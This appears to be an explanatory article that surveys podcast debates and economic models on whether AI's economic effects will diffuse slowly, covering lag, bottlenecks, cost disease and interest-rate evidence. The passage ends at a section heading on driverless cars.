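# Slow economic diffusion as an objection to short AI timelines in podcast interviews

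## What does a podcast guest mean by saying that AI will diffuse slowly?

Economists call the spread of a technology from its inventors to everyone else "diffusion". Since late 2024, guests on technology and economics podcasts have also used the word for an objection to forecasts that artificial intelligence will remake the economy within a few years. They argue that the models may improve as fast as their makers expect, but that firms, regulators and habits will take years or decades to adjust. In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that "diffusion is cope", a comforting excuse for models that cannot yet do the work. Patel argued that an AI that could do the work ought to be easier to take on than a new employee. Amodei replied, in Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that diffusion is "very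 real", and that AI will spread faster than any earlier technology but "not infinitely fast".

### The terms

*Capability* means what an AI system can do when used well, whether or not anyone uses it. *Diffusion* is the technology's subsequent spread through firms, households and governments, including the changes they make to use it. The *diffusion lag* is the time between a capability existing and its economic effects appearing. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, argues with his co-author Sayash Kapoor that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity or the internet. His slides for *AI as Normal Technology* divide the process into four stages: capabilities, products, early adoption and adaptation.

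*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Guests set different thresholds for it, which affects the dates they give. Amodei forecasts a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can use the same software as a person at a desk. Narayanan, on Hard Fork's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology? + HatGPT* (2025), expected AI companies to start declaring AGI within a couple of years, but he also expected that the systems they called AGI would be unable to replace workers across the whole range of their tasks.

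*Superintelligence* is a higher bar. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, uses the word for an AI agent that is better than the best humans at every relevant cognitive task. He gave this definition while debating Narayanan in Bankless' *AI DEBATE* (2025), and added that the margin could be slight. (The Bankless transcript attaches each man's name to the other's words, so anyone looking up the quotations will find them under the wrong speaker.)

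*Transformative AI* is AI whose effect on the economy is comparable in size to that of the Industrial Revolution, however quickly it happens. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Patel interviewed at the Progress Conference in 2024, put typical growth during the Industrial Revolution at about 1.5% a year, so a change of that size could happen without any single year looking remarkable.

### Later, smaller, or not yet possible

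Suppose that in 2029 an AI company announces a system that can handle any motor-insurance claim, from the first phone call to the payment. By 2032 insurers' costs have fallen only a little, and a podcast guest explains this by saying that AI is diffusing slowly. He could mean at least three things.

One meaning is a *lag* between when an AI system works and when it has its full economic effect. For example, a working system for insurers might be announced in 2029, but insurers begin trials only in 2031, the regulator requires a human signature until 2036, and the last large insurer doesn't replace its old software until 2049. The savings then arrive in full, but twenty years after the announcement.

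He could instead mean that AI's effect has a *ceiling*. Every insurer had the system running by 2031, but handling claims was only a tenth of their costs, and most of the rest went on repairs and hospital bills. If claims handling became free, costs would fall by a tenth, and waiting until 2049 would not increase the saving. Repairs and hospital bills are the *bottleneck*, the part that limits the overall improvement however fast or cheap the other parts become.

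The problem may instead be a *missing capability*. The system does well in demonstrations and handles routine claims, but it never learns, as an experienced handler does, which garages padded their bills last spring, so insurers who try it keep their staff. In that case 2029 was the wrong date, and "diffusion" is an excuse for the error.

Guests make all of these claims, sometimes in one answer. In Patel's *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* (2026), the economist Alex Imas gave a clear historical example of lag: machines took twenty years, from 1920 to 1940, to replace telephone operators, although the technology already existed. His fellow guest Trammell also made a claim about lag when he called the licensing rules and political habits that reserve some jobs for humans "transitional". He thinks they will slow AI down for a while and then give way to competition. Amodei's examples came from medicine.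 He said that Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone, and that health workers are still trying to eradicate polio some fifty years after the vaccine. He regards polio as the hardest case and expects most of the economy to adopt AI faster.

Cowen argued that there is a limit to how much AI can raise growth. He told Patel that as intelligence becomes plentiful, the other inputs to production constrain output more, and additional intelligence is worth less. He pointed out that much of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water for reasons other than a shortage of intelligence. He expected AI to add about half a percentage point to annual growth. Over forty years, that would make the economy about 22% larger than it would otherwise have been, which is a large gain but far below the growth of 20% a year or more that Patel had asked about. Cowen also said that about half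 of the US economy (government, healthcare, education, nonprofits) would take "say, 30 years" to adapt, which is a claim about delay. The two claims are compatible but need separate evidence, because hospitals' slowness to adopt software doesn't show how much richer a country becomes once they have adopted it.

Patel himself makes the missing-capability claim. He told Amodei in the same interview that he has spent years trying to build AI tools for his podcast, for tasks that should suit a language model perfectly, such as picking the best clips from a transcript. He said the models do perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job and he can't coach them to improve as he would an employee, so he still hires people. His experience is hard to explain by a lag in adoption, because he doesn't need approval from a regulator or purchasing department to use the software, though it is only one person's workflow.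 Amodei responded with the example of programming, where some Anthropic engineers no longer write any code themselves.

The two men largely agreed about the systems of early 2026. Amodei did not believe that "we're basically at AGI", and he said that if the country of geniuses existed, everyone in the room would know. They disagreed about how long after its arrival the revenue would come.

The best evidence for telling these claims apart comes from the firms that adopted AI first and most thoroughly. If the problem is a lag, those firms should already show large gains while the average firm shows little. If there is a ceiling, even their gains will be modest. If a capability is missing, they will have kept their staff and be waiting for the next model. National productivity figures are much less help in the early years, since a nearly flat line is consistent with all of these claims.

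Narayanan is also giving advice when he says that AI will diffuse slowly. In the Bankless debate, he told Kokotajlo that "normal technology" is a prescription as well as a prediction. People can decline to put AI systems in charge of factories or to let them run unsupervised, and he thinks they should. He conceded that things could go very differently in a country that suspended civil liberties and reorganised its economy as if for war. His forecast therefore depends in part on people taking his advice.

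### Two dates that need not agree

In the version of the insurer example with the lag, one guest might say in 2026 that AGI will arrive in 2029, and another that ordinary working life will look much the same until 2049. Both can be right, even if a listener hears a twenty-year disagreement, because the first guest is dating a capability and the second is dating its effects. They contradict each other only if they give different dates for the same event, or different lengths for the gap between the capability and its effects.

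In the Bankless debate, Kokotajlo and Narayanan both said that the world of 2027 would look much like the world of 2025, so an uneventful economy in 2027 would count against neither of them. They disagreed about what would happen after that. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the AI companies spend 2027 automating their own research out of public view, and the economy starts to change in 2028. He expected the move from superintelligence to a fully automated economy to take about a year, and he took Narayanan to expect about twenty. Kokotajlo then asked Narayanan whether he doubted that superintelligence would come soon, and whether he also doubted that it would transform the economy quickly if it did. Narayanan said yes to both. Few guests separate the two doubts so plainly. Because Narayanan does, the early arrival of superintelligence would not by itself show that he was wrong about the economy.

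Cowen told Patel that he trusts the AI experts on what the models will be able to do, and that he thinks most economists are "asleep" on that question. But he trusts the scholars who study how new technologies spread, and thinks the AI people are "basically totally wrong" about that. The weakness in this argument is that those scholars' expertise comes from studying electricity and the printing press, and people disagree about whether AI will behave like those technologies.

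For Amodei, the lag between AI's capabilities and the revenue they bring in is a business problem, because Anthropic has to order data centres a year or two before it can use them. Its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and stood at an annual rate of roughly $10 billion at the start of 2026, so the same growth would take it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. He told Patel that if he bought enough computing power to match that figure and revenue came in at $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. He therefore buys hundreds of billions of dollars' worth instead. Patel observed that the same restraint would make sense for somebody who expected the models themselves to improve more slowly, and he has a point, since an outsider could not tell the two reasons apart from the spending.

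The main interviews run from January 2025 to the summer of 2026. Kokotajlo and Narayanan had already appeared together in Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024). Kokotajlo later explained his timeline at greater length to 80,000 Hours and argued with Kapoor before a San Francisco audience on *Hard Fork* (2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discussed the subject with Cowen in May 2025 and, alongside his colleague Peter McCrory, on Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* in 2026.

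| Date | Interviewer or show | Guest | Expected date of capability | Expected lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 (recorded 2024) | Patel | Tyler Cowen | AI may regularly beat human experts on economics questions in under three years | About 30 years for the slower half of the US economy |
| 18 April 2025 | Hard Fork | Arvind Narayanan | Companies declare AGI within a couple of years; real replacements for workers take much longer | World qualitatively different in "a decade or two" |
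| 4 June 2025 | Bankless | Daniel Kokotajlo | Superintelligence in 2027, in his scenario | About one year |
| 4 June 2025 | Bankless | Arvind Narayanan | Doubts that superintelligence, on some definitions, will ever exist | Decades |
| 2025 | 80,000 Hours (first of two episodes) | Daniel Kokotajlo | AGI in 2029 (median) | About one year after superintelligence |
| February 2026 | Patel | Dario Amodei | "Country of geniuses" in one to three years (even odds); within ten years (90%) | One or two years to trillions of dollars in revenue, five at the outside |
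| 4 June 2026 | Patel | Alex Imas and Phil Trammell | Imas distrusts individual forecasts | Twenty years in the past case of telephone operators |
| 19 June 2026 | Hard Fork | Daniel Kokotajlo and Sayash Kapoor | Kokotajlo: unprecedented acceleration "just around the corner" | Kapoor: AI spreads like a "normal" technology |

Except for Narayanan, the guests who name a date for capability are within a few years of one another, though Cowen's test is far easier than Amodei's or Kokotajlo's. Estimates of the diffusion lag range from one year to thirty or more. These estimates also measure different things, so comparing them directly hides some of the disagreement. Amodei's lag of one to five years ends when AI earns trillions of dollars, in a world economy that Patel put at about a hundred trillion, whereas Kokotajlo's one-year lag ends when machines do all the work. Kokotajlo therefore disagrees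 with Amodei much more than a reader would infer from the lags alone, and with Cowen even more.

Speakers also mean different things by "slow." In July 2026, Kokotajlo returned to 80,000 Hours to recommend that the United States and China agree to deliberately slow AI development. Rodriguez and Cox say in their introduction to the episode that, under this slowdown, growth would still roughly double each year, and only 8% of Americans would have a paid job by the mid-2030s.

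## Why do some economists expect modest growth even from very capable AI?

Cowen is an unusual sceptic because he has few doubts about the technology itself. He told Patel that he saw more potential in AI than he had a year earlier, and that future systems would be both smart and conscientious. He still expected them to add only about half a percentage point to annual economic growth, partly because of delay and partly because of limits.

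### Half a point a year

Cowen expected the slow half of the US economy to take 30 years to adapt to AI. He guessed that government consumption is about 18% of the economy, health care almost 20% and education 6 or 7%, with nonprofits, whose share he didn't know, making up the rest of that half. These sectors are slow because a hospital or school that uses AI badly doesn't go bankrupt and get replaced by a better one. Less regulated businesses would adapt quickly, but this would give the economy as a whole only "a modest boost".

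Energy was one of his main examples of the other inputs that would limit growth once intelligence was plentiful. He said new nuclear plants could take ten years or more and would supply a "smidgen" of the energy Patel's vision required.

Cowen counted some activity twice in his list of slow sectors, because public schools belong to both government and education, and many hospitals are nonprofits. But his argument would work the same way if these sectors made up 40% of the economy.

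An extra half a percentage point of growth a year makes output about 16% higher after 30 years and 22% higher after 40. Cowen said that over such a period it would "transform the entire world", but the growth figure alone doesn't establish that. If the economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year, the extra half point means that it reaches in year 40 the size it would have reached in year 50. Ten years of ordinary growth is a large gain, but few people would say that the American economy was transformed between 2015 and 2025. Cowen's example of a drug that arrives in ten years instead of twenty is more persuasive, because the value of being alive to take it mostly doesn't appear in output. His claim about transformation depends on there being many benefits of that kind.

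### Cost disease and a ceiling of two

A string quartet needs four players today, as it did in 1800. Factory workers have become far more productive since then and their wages have risen, so concert promoters have to pay musicians more to keep them from taking other jobs. This makes music more expensive relative to manufactured goods, an effect economists call *cost disease*. As sectors with slow productivity growth become relatively expensive, they take a larger share of spending, and the economy's average growth rate falls towards theirs.

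A small example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that an economy has two halves, goods and care, and that people want them in fixed proportions. Workers can move between the two. At the start, one unit of total output takes half a unit of labour in goods and half a unit in care. AI then makes the goods workers ten times as productive, so the same output takes 0.05 units of labour in goods and still takes 0.5 in care. With the same workforce, output rises by a factor of

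1 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8.

Most goods workers have moved into care, which now accounts for 91% of both employment and spending. If AI made goods entirely free, output would double (1 / 0.5 = 2), which is the most that improvements in goods alone could achieve.

The ceiling doesn't determine how fast the gain arrives. If the 1.8-fold gain arrives over 10 years, it adds about 6% a year to growth, which would be extraordinary for a rich country. Spread over 30 years, it adds about 2% a year. So someone who thinks half the economy is out of AI's reach can still expect a decade of very fast growth, followed by a return to normal.

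Cowen's half a percentage point a year comes to 16% over 30 years, and in the example economy that gain requires goods workers to become only about 38% more productive. The slow half is therefore not enough to explain his forecast. He must also believe that AI will do rather little for the fast half, or that workers and money will not move to where they are needed. This depends on his general point about other inputs, for which he offered no calculation.

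### Patel's replies

Patel objected that cost disease depends on a shortage of workers, which is what pushes up the barber's wage. If AI workers can be copied, he said, every barbershop and restaurant, not only Google, can have a thousand times the staff. In the example, a tenfold gain in both halves multiplies output by ten, which removes the ceiling on output. Cowen answered that barbers and string quartets are only the familiar illustration of a wider problem, scarce inputs. This is a fair answer, but he then has to name inputs that AI cannot supply or help to supply. Besides energy, he named regulation and people's resistance to change.

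Patel and Cowen also argued about talent. Patel cited Alex Tabarrok, who writes a blog with Cowen. If one American worker in a thousand is a genius, the country has about 164,000 of them, and AI could provide a thousand times as many. Cowen replied that the labour market pays very little for IQ, and that the most successful people have a rare combination of eight or nine strengths. Patel said that AI systems would have the other strengths too, and Cowen granted that they would be conscientious. This weakens his argument somewhat, because a strength that software can copy doesn't stay scarce for long.

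Patel then raised the population-based growth models of Charles Jones, a Stanford economist. In these models, new ideas come from people, so a much larger population of researchers produces much faster growth. If AI systems count as researchers, the models predict explosive growth. Cowen rejected the models because they rely on a single factor. He pointed out that Renaissance Florence, with about 60,000 people, produced more lasting art than far larger places. He wasn't sure that doubling the world's population would noticeably change the growth rate.

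Patel asked whether today's economy could exist with a tenth of today's people. Cowen said no, but he called the relationship "oddly asymmetric". Shrinking an organisation can destroy it, he argued, but growing it doesn't improve it in proportion. This asymmetry is hard to reconcile with the last two centuries, in which the population rose from about one billion to eight billion and people became much richer. Cowen accepted that Malthus and Ricardo, the classical economists who worried most about diminishing returns, had been too pessimistic. His use of Jones was also awkward, because a few minutes earlier he had cited Jones as an expert who doesn't forecast very rapid growth, but he didn't accept the model behind that conclusion.

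China was Patel's best example. After Deng Xiaoping took power, the Chinese economy grew by about 10% a year for decades, which suggests that bottlenecks in power, construction and training can be overcome quite fast. Cowen replied that China had started from an income of about $200 a head and remains a middle-income country. Most economists would accept the distinction, since a poor country can copy machines and methods that richer countries have already developed. But if AI researchers produced a large stock of new designs that nobody had yet built, a rich country would have some catching up to do as well. The Chinese case shows that a physical economy can expand at 10% a year when people know what to build, but not whether AI would supply that knowledge.

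### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

Cowen complained to Patel that nobody had built "a real model" of why technology would start to spread faster than it has in the past. Several economists had by then published models of explosive growth from AI, but these cover what happens once machines do the work and include little about how quickly firms adopt the machines. Jones and Tonetti later made the most detailed case for a slow acceleration in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), a draft whose numbers they describe as preliminary.

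In their model, the economy produces output from a fixed list of tasks, all of them essential. A person or a machine can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. The tasks are *weak links*: doing one superbly doesn't make up for doing another badly. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), a set of slides from February, gives radiologists as an example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them, because software would soon read the scans. There are more radiologists today, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job.

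The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, and it determines how weak the links are. If it is zero, tasks must be done in fixed proportions, as in the example of goods and care. If it is one, unlimited output of a single task would make total output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, partly because many studies of capital and labour find values below one.

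They also point out that the share of US business income going to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Computing became so cheap that people spent a smaller part of their income on it. The trend may be reversing. Patel noted in his 2026 interview with Imas and Trammell that Nvidia's H100, a chip for running AI, cost more to rent than it had three years before, although better chips had come out since. If AI keeps creating new uses for computing, the past share is a poor guide to how much people will spend on it.

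Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI could do half of all paid work, the cognitive half, at no cost, GDP would rise by less than a fifth. Labour receives about two-thirds of GDP, so this work is worth about a third. The result is very sensitive to the elasticity, which economists know only roughly. With an elasticity of 0.5, GDP would rise by 50%, and with 0.75 it would more than triple. The calculation also assumes that no workers or machines move to other work. If the people whom AI replaced could do the remaining human work equally well, that work would have twice as many workers, and the gain would be nearly a half. But an accountant needs time to retrain as an electrician, so retraining time accounts for part of the difference between a fifth and a half.

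To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. Automation raises output, more output pays for more research, and research improves the machines, which take over more tasks. They base the loop's speed on American history. By their estimate, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so they took over a little under 2% of the remaining human tasks each year. Machines also improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. In a second version of the model, Jones and Tonetti apply the computer industry's record, where the gap was 9.5 points, to the whole economy.

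| | AI continues the past (private business) | AI breaks with the past (computer industry) |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead in improvement over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | About 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Growth later | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks |

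Infinite income in the model means that growth speeds up without limit as the last human tasks disappear. No economy can have infinite income, so something the model omits would eventually have to stop the acceleration. In the slower version, whether machines eventually do every task or never manage the last 3% makes almost no difference for 75 years. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

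This argument differs from Cowen's, although both involve bottlenecks. Firms in the model switch to machines on the day that machines become cheaper, with no delays from committees, old software or regulators, so the slow growth comes entirely from weak links and from how fast the machines improve. Past delays still affect the model indirectly, because the historical figures record when firms actually automated a task rather than when they first could have. Any slow adoption in the past therefore appears in the model as a limitation of the machines.

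The historical figures are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each sector and judge how far machines did each one in each period, a measurement they call "heroic". When they halve the tool's automation rate, their estimate of the machines' lead in private business drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The projections have also changed between versions. In February, Jones's chart showed incomes 19% above trend at the second of its marked dates. The corresponding figure was 13% in the March draft and 15% in Jones's May slides. In the fast scenario, projected growth in 2040 rose from nearly 10% to 13%.

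### Does the past rate of automation still apply?

The human share of tasks would fall from 19% to 5% around 2100 at the historical pace, or in the 2050s at the computer industry's pace. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on whether AI will take over tasks at a rate that economists have already seen. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) doubts that it will. He observes that nothing in the model is specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognised all of its parts ten years ago. Research in the model improves every task together, whereas real companies would aim their research at whichever task was holding them back. The model also doesn't separate AI research from other research, so it cannot represent AI systems that improve AI systems. Coey admits that proposing changes to the model is much easier than building one that includes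 them.

Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes a stronger form of the objection and forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The historical data end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have affected them much. The post predicts that robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030. If so, people would stop being the weak link, and the elasticity that slows growth in the model would hardly matter. The post accepts that energy and other limits would remain.

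The criticism of the data is sound, and the fast version of the model answers only part of it, since its pace is still based on the past. The forecast about robots is much less secure. It relies on rapid progress in software and other cognitive tasks carrying over to physical ones, and the post mostly asserts that it will. Someone who accepts Jones and Tonetti's framework should forecast explosive growth if they expect capable robots in 2030 but not if they expect them in 2060, so two such people would be disagreeing about a capability. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, cites another recent model in which runaway growth still happens despite the bottlenecks, as long as machines take over tasks fast enough.

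Jones argues that weak links delay the large gains from AI, because most of them must be removed before growth accelerates much. He doesn't present them as a reason to expect little from AI, and he thinks it will change the world more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

### Economists who allow for double digits

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, has raised his growth estimates considerably. In Clearer Thinking's *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?* (2026), he recalled predicting in 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out, that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to growth for a decade. That adds up to about 16%, as much as Cowen expects in thirty years. Korinek now thinks growth could reach double digits, though he was still working on the model and had no final figures.

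Korinek gave four reasons for the change, all feedback loops. The economy can manufacture machines that do whatever a worker can do, so the supply of labour no longer depends on births. These machines can also do research, which gets more output from the same resources. Better AI software helps to write still better AI software, and it also helps to design chips that run more of it. But he estimated that only 10 to 20% of the economy is purely cognitive work, so very fast growth also needs robots. In the earlier example, if a fifth of the economy became free and people still wanted everything in fixed proportions, output could rise by at most a quarter.

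Korinek also explained how other economists reach very low numbers. They estimate the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect and the saving on those tasks, then multiply the two. If AI affects 5% of the economy and cuts costs there by 14%, for instance, the total gain is 0.7%, or 0.07% a year over a decade. This is about what Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, forecast in 2024. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and got 0.7 points a year, ten times as much. The method is reasonable for a known technology, but, as Korinek said, it doesn't account for improvements in AI after the date of the estimate, and Acemoglu made his when the systems could do far less.

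Trammell, who heads economics research at Epoch AI, argued on its podcast that the standard models can mislead in either direction. Jones's older model has no upper limit on how much research can happen at once, so enough researchers could make any amount of progress in an afternoon. Trammell said that this "just can't be right" because, however many engineers a factory brings in to improve its assembly line, they can achieve only so much in five minutes. A model with that limit would predict slower growth.

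But AI may also remove a limit that economists have overlooked. Large research projects go slowly partly because people struggle to share what they know. An AI system could be several times larger than a human mind and hold the whole project at once. Removing that bottleneck would speed up growth by more than economists' models predict. For each item on Cowen's list, we can also ask whether AI would remove it. Energy is scarce today, and AI could plausibly help build power stations, but it is harder to see how more intelligence would persuade a town to accept one.

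Trammell told Patel that if AI could replace enough workers to create a new kind of political problem, he would expect the economy to be growing very fast. AI could replace that many workers without such fast growth if it cost only slightly less than they did, but he thought that a narrow possibility.

### Services that people want from people

Even if hospitals adopt AI and voters accept it, some customers will still want a human being, and better machines do not help with that. Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, calls this the *relational sector*: goods and services that people value partly because a person was involved. He thinks ballerinas and other performers are a misleading example. He prefers the example of a doctor who leaves all the paperwork and analysis to machines but still sits down with the patient to explain the diagnosis. The doctor's job survives if patients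 will pay more for that conversation.

A large relational sector, where people pay for human company, would hold down measured growth because an hour of company always takes an hour of someone's time. This would be a form of cost disease caused by people's preference for human services, even when machines are very capable. Suppose that people spend 90% of their income on such services, whose output hardly grows, and 10% on machine-made goods, whose output grows by 50% a year. Measured growth is then about 5%.

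Imas has some experimental evidence for the preference. He and his colleagues asked people to pay real money for an art print. When there was only one copy, people paid much more for a print by a human artist than for one by AI. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human artist's print fell a lot, while the price of the AI print didn't change. Imas takes this to mean that buyers were paying for a connection with the artist. The result also suggests that the premium is fragile, since it shrank when the print was no longer unique. Imas called the relational sector a scenario, not a forecast, and complained that economists have almost no data on how much extra people would pay for a human in most jobs.

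Trammell doubts that the relational sector will grow large. He asked Patel to imagine a Mongolian centuries ago trying to predict what people will buy once machines are plentiful. People want only so many horses and tents and so much yoghurt, so this forecaster might conclude that they would spend nearly all their money on singers. Instead, inventors came up with thousands of new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Trammell expects the same with AI, "though it could go either way". The relational sector takes over only if people tire of machine-made goods faster than machines can produce them, and new kinds of goods keep delaying that.

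On the podcast, Trammell imagined an economy that consumes nothing but horses. Its GDP doubles each time the herd doubles, and this can continue forever, but its people never live as well as a middle-class American. Growth rates are therefore a poor measure of how much a technology has changed people's lives, because growth can be high when people get more of the same and modest when they get something entirely new. This supports Cowen's view a little, since half a percentage point of measured growth might include a cure for dementia.

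Patel raised a different problem for the relational sector. People in the human economy spend part of their wages on things that machines make, but a factory run by machines doesn't buy coffee from a human barista, so money leaves the human economy. Trammell added that people who always want more capital save more than others, and would eventually own most of the wealth and decide what the economy produces. Imas replied that rich people die, and that they have usually spent their fortunes or given them away.

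### What interest rates would show

Cowen also argued that investors as a group were not expecting very rapid growth soon, since real interest rates and share prices looked "startlingly normal" to him in 2024.

For interest rates, the theory behind this is standard. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and good reason to borrow and spend some of the money early. Lenders must then offer savers a higher return. In the simplest textbook version,

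real interest rate = impatience + (aversion to uneven spending × expected growth).

If impatience is 1% and the aversion is 1, the real interest rate is 3% when people expect 2% growth and 21% when they expect 20% growth. Many economists prefer a higher value for the aversion, which makes the effect larger. Long-term real rates in rich countries have been in the low single digits or below throughout this century, so investors have almost certainly not been confidently expecting explosive growth. The yield on a thirty-year bond would reflect even a boom expected to begin in 2040.

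Stable interest rates are weaker evidence against a boom that investors consider possible but unlikely. With the same numbers, a one-in-ten chance of 20% growth for the next decade raises the ten-year interest rate by only about 0.9 percentage points. Rates move that much for many reasons, so nobody could tell from the rate alone that AI was responsible.

Trammell also pointed out to Patel that the interest rate depends on what one measures it in. If one robot can build a hundred in a year, the return measured in robots is enormous. But if the price of a robot in ballet tickets falls to a hundredth of what it was, the owner can see no more ballet than before. Published real rates are based on the prices of what consumers buy, so in an economy where people mainly wanted human services, these rates could stay ordinary while factories multiplied.

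Share prices are a worse test. Faster growth raises future profits, but it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them, and in the simple version above the two effects cancel out. If people were more averse to uneven spending than that version assumes, share prices as a whole would fall. The profits might also go to companies that aren't yet on the stock market. Cowen gave this as a reason for not betting on AI with his own savings, because he suspected that Silicon Valley had learned to keep the gains in private hands. If he is right, public share prices should look normal whether or not a boom is coming, which weakens his use of them as evidence. The effect may be small, since Trammell put privately held companies, leaving out tiny firms, at well under 20% of the US corporate sector's value.

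Cowen was describing the markets of 2024, and interest rates and prices may have changed in the two years since. Even current figures would be weaker evidence than he wanted, because they reflect investors' beliefs about both AI's abilities and its spread. Cowen thinks most economists aren't paying enough attention to AI's abilities, and he gave no reason to think bond traders are paying more. Someone who expects AGI in 2029 to add only half a percentage point to growth should predict almost the same interest rates as someone who expects no AGI at all.

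## Why do Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects to take decades?

Firms in Jones and Tonetti's model adopt a machine as soon as it becomes cheaper than a person. Narayanan and Kapoor focus mainly on why real firms take much longer. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they forecast that AI will take decades to transform the economy, however fast the underlying methods improve. They also argue that slow contact with the real world holds back the technology itself, and most of the later debate has been about this second claim.

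### From the laboratory to the economy

The four stages on Narayanan's slides roughly match the essay's stages of invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. He also described his four stages in an interview with the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly.

*Invention* is the development of new methods, such as the large language model. Its pace depends on research ideas and computing power. Narayanan and Kapoor describe it as a ladder on which each rung reduces the work of getting a computer to do something new. Machine learning was one rung, because it let programmers collect examples instead of writing rules. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have been climbing it quickly.

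Narayanan's example of a *product* is an AI code editor. The slow part of building a product is turning a model that usually works into something customers can depend on, a difference he calls the "capability-reliability gap". Test scores are a poor measure of this gap. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of test takers on the American bar exam, but that exam mostly rewards legal knowledge, which language models are good at retrieving. Preparing a court filing takes judgement, and reasonable lawyers disagree about what a good one looks like. Products also need a lot of ordinary engineering. Social media recommendation systems use general learning methods, but the code around them can run to about a million lines.

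Then people have to *learn to use* the product, as individuals are doing when they make simple apps with AI. How long this takes depends on how quickly they change their habits. In September 2025 the pair reported in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after the first one was released. But this example also counts against their argument, because use of the thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, an improvement to the product that removed most of the need to learn.

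*Adaptation*, the change in business models, laws and norms, is the hardest step to predict because it often requires many people to change at once. Narayanan's slides give the example of "extreme personalization", which would presumably disrupt any company that sells the same program to everyone. He and Kapoor cite air traffic control as a case where adaptation has failed, since it still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

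Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an outside commentary on the essay, stresses that each step depends on progress in the ones before it. Suppose, for illustration, that invention takes 3 years, product development 5, learning 7 and adaptation 15. A new kind of AI would then take 30 years to have its full effect, and making invention instantaneous would cut the total only to 27. But an AI that writes software well would also shorten product development, and one that needs no instruction would shorten learning. The argument therefore works only if AI can't speed up the slow steps much.

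Narayanan and Kapoor repeatedly find that AI speeds up parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, while the bottleneck is a regulation or some other outside constraint. They think this pattern holds generally.

### Electric motors and factory floors

Their main historical example is the electrification of factories, which they take from the economic historian Paul David. Electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882.

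A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft down to the machines. The machines that needed the most power stood closest to the engine, regardless of the order of the work. When electricity arrived, many owners replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved them little, so they had good reason to be unenthusiastic about electricity.

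The large gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and build the factory around a production line. Workers had more autonomy in these factories, so firms had to change how they hired and trained people. Manufacturers in different industries had to find the best arrangement by experiment.

Steam was also slow to raise productivity. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (cited in IMF, 2025) found that its effect came only after 1830, some sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine. This was partly because the industries using steam were at first too small a share of the economy to affect overall productivity. AI doesn't have this problem to the same degree, since office work is a large part of any rich economy.

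AI also reaches its users over an existing network. To supply electricity, power companies had to build stations and run cables, and a factory owner with a working steam engine had good reason to wait until it wore out before switching. AI should therefore avoid some of the forty-year delay that electrification had.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion". In the 1990s, they recall, a household might wait years for computer prices to fall, try the internet at work in the meantime, and then buy a slow dial-up connection when there were few websites to visit. By the time the internet was fast, the family knew how to use it. A new AI feature reaches everyone on the same day, so people have to decide at once whether to use it, and mostly they don't. They think this simultaneous release makes AI feel like a tsunami but has probably made it spread only slightly faster.

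Narayanan and Kapoor don't put a number on "slightly", and we can't work one out from David's history, because the wiring and the redesign happened at the same time. If wiring and old engines explain half of the forty years, the comparable figure for AI is twenty years, which is still decades, but only just.

*AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the comparison between AI and earlier technologies. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with those technologies. This is correct. Two technologies can both spend fifteen years in limited use and then behave differently, and an electric motor could never help an owner plan a new factory. Narayanan and Kapoor reply to this sort of criticism that they are recommending we treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, not sorting technologies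 into normal and abnormal ones. But their forecast that the effects will take decades still depends on the comparison.

### Why driverless cars took so long

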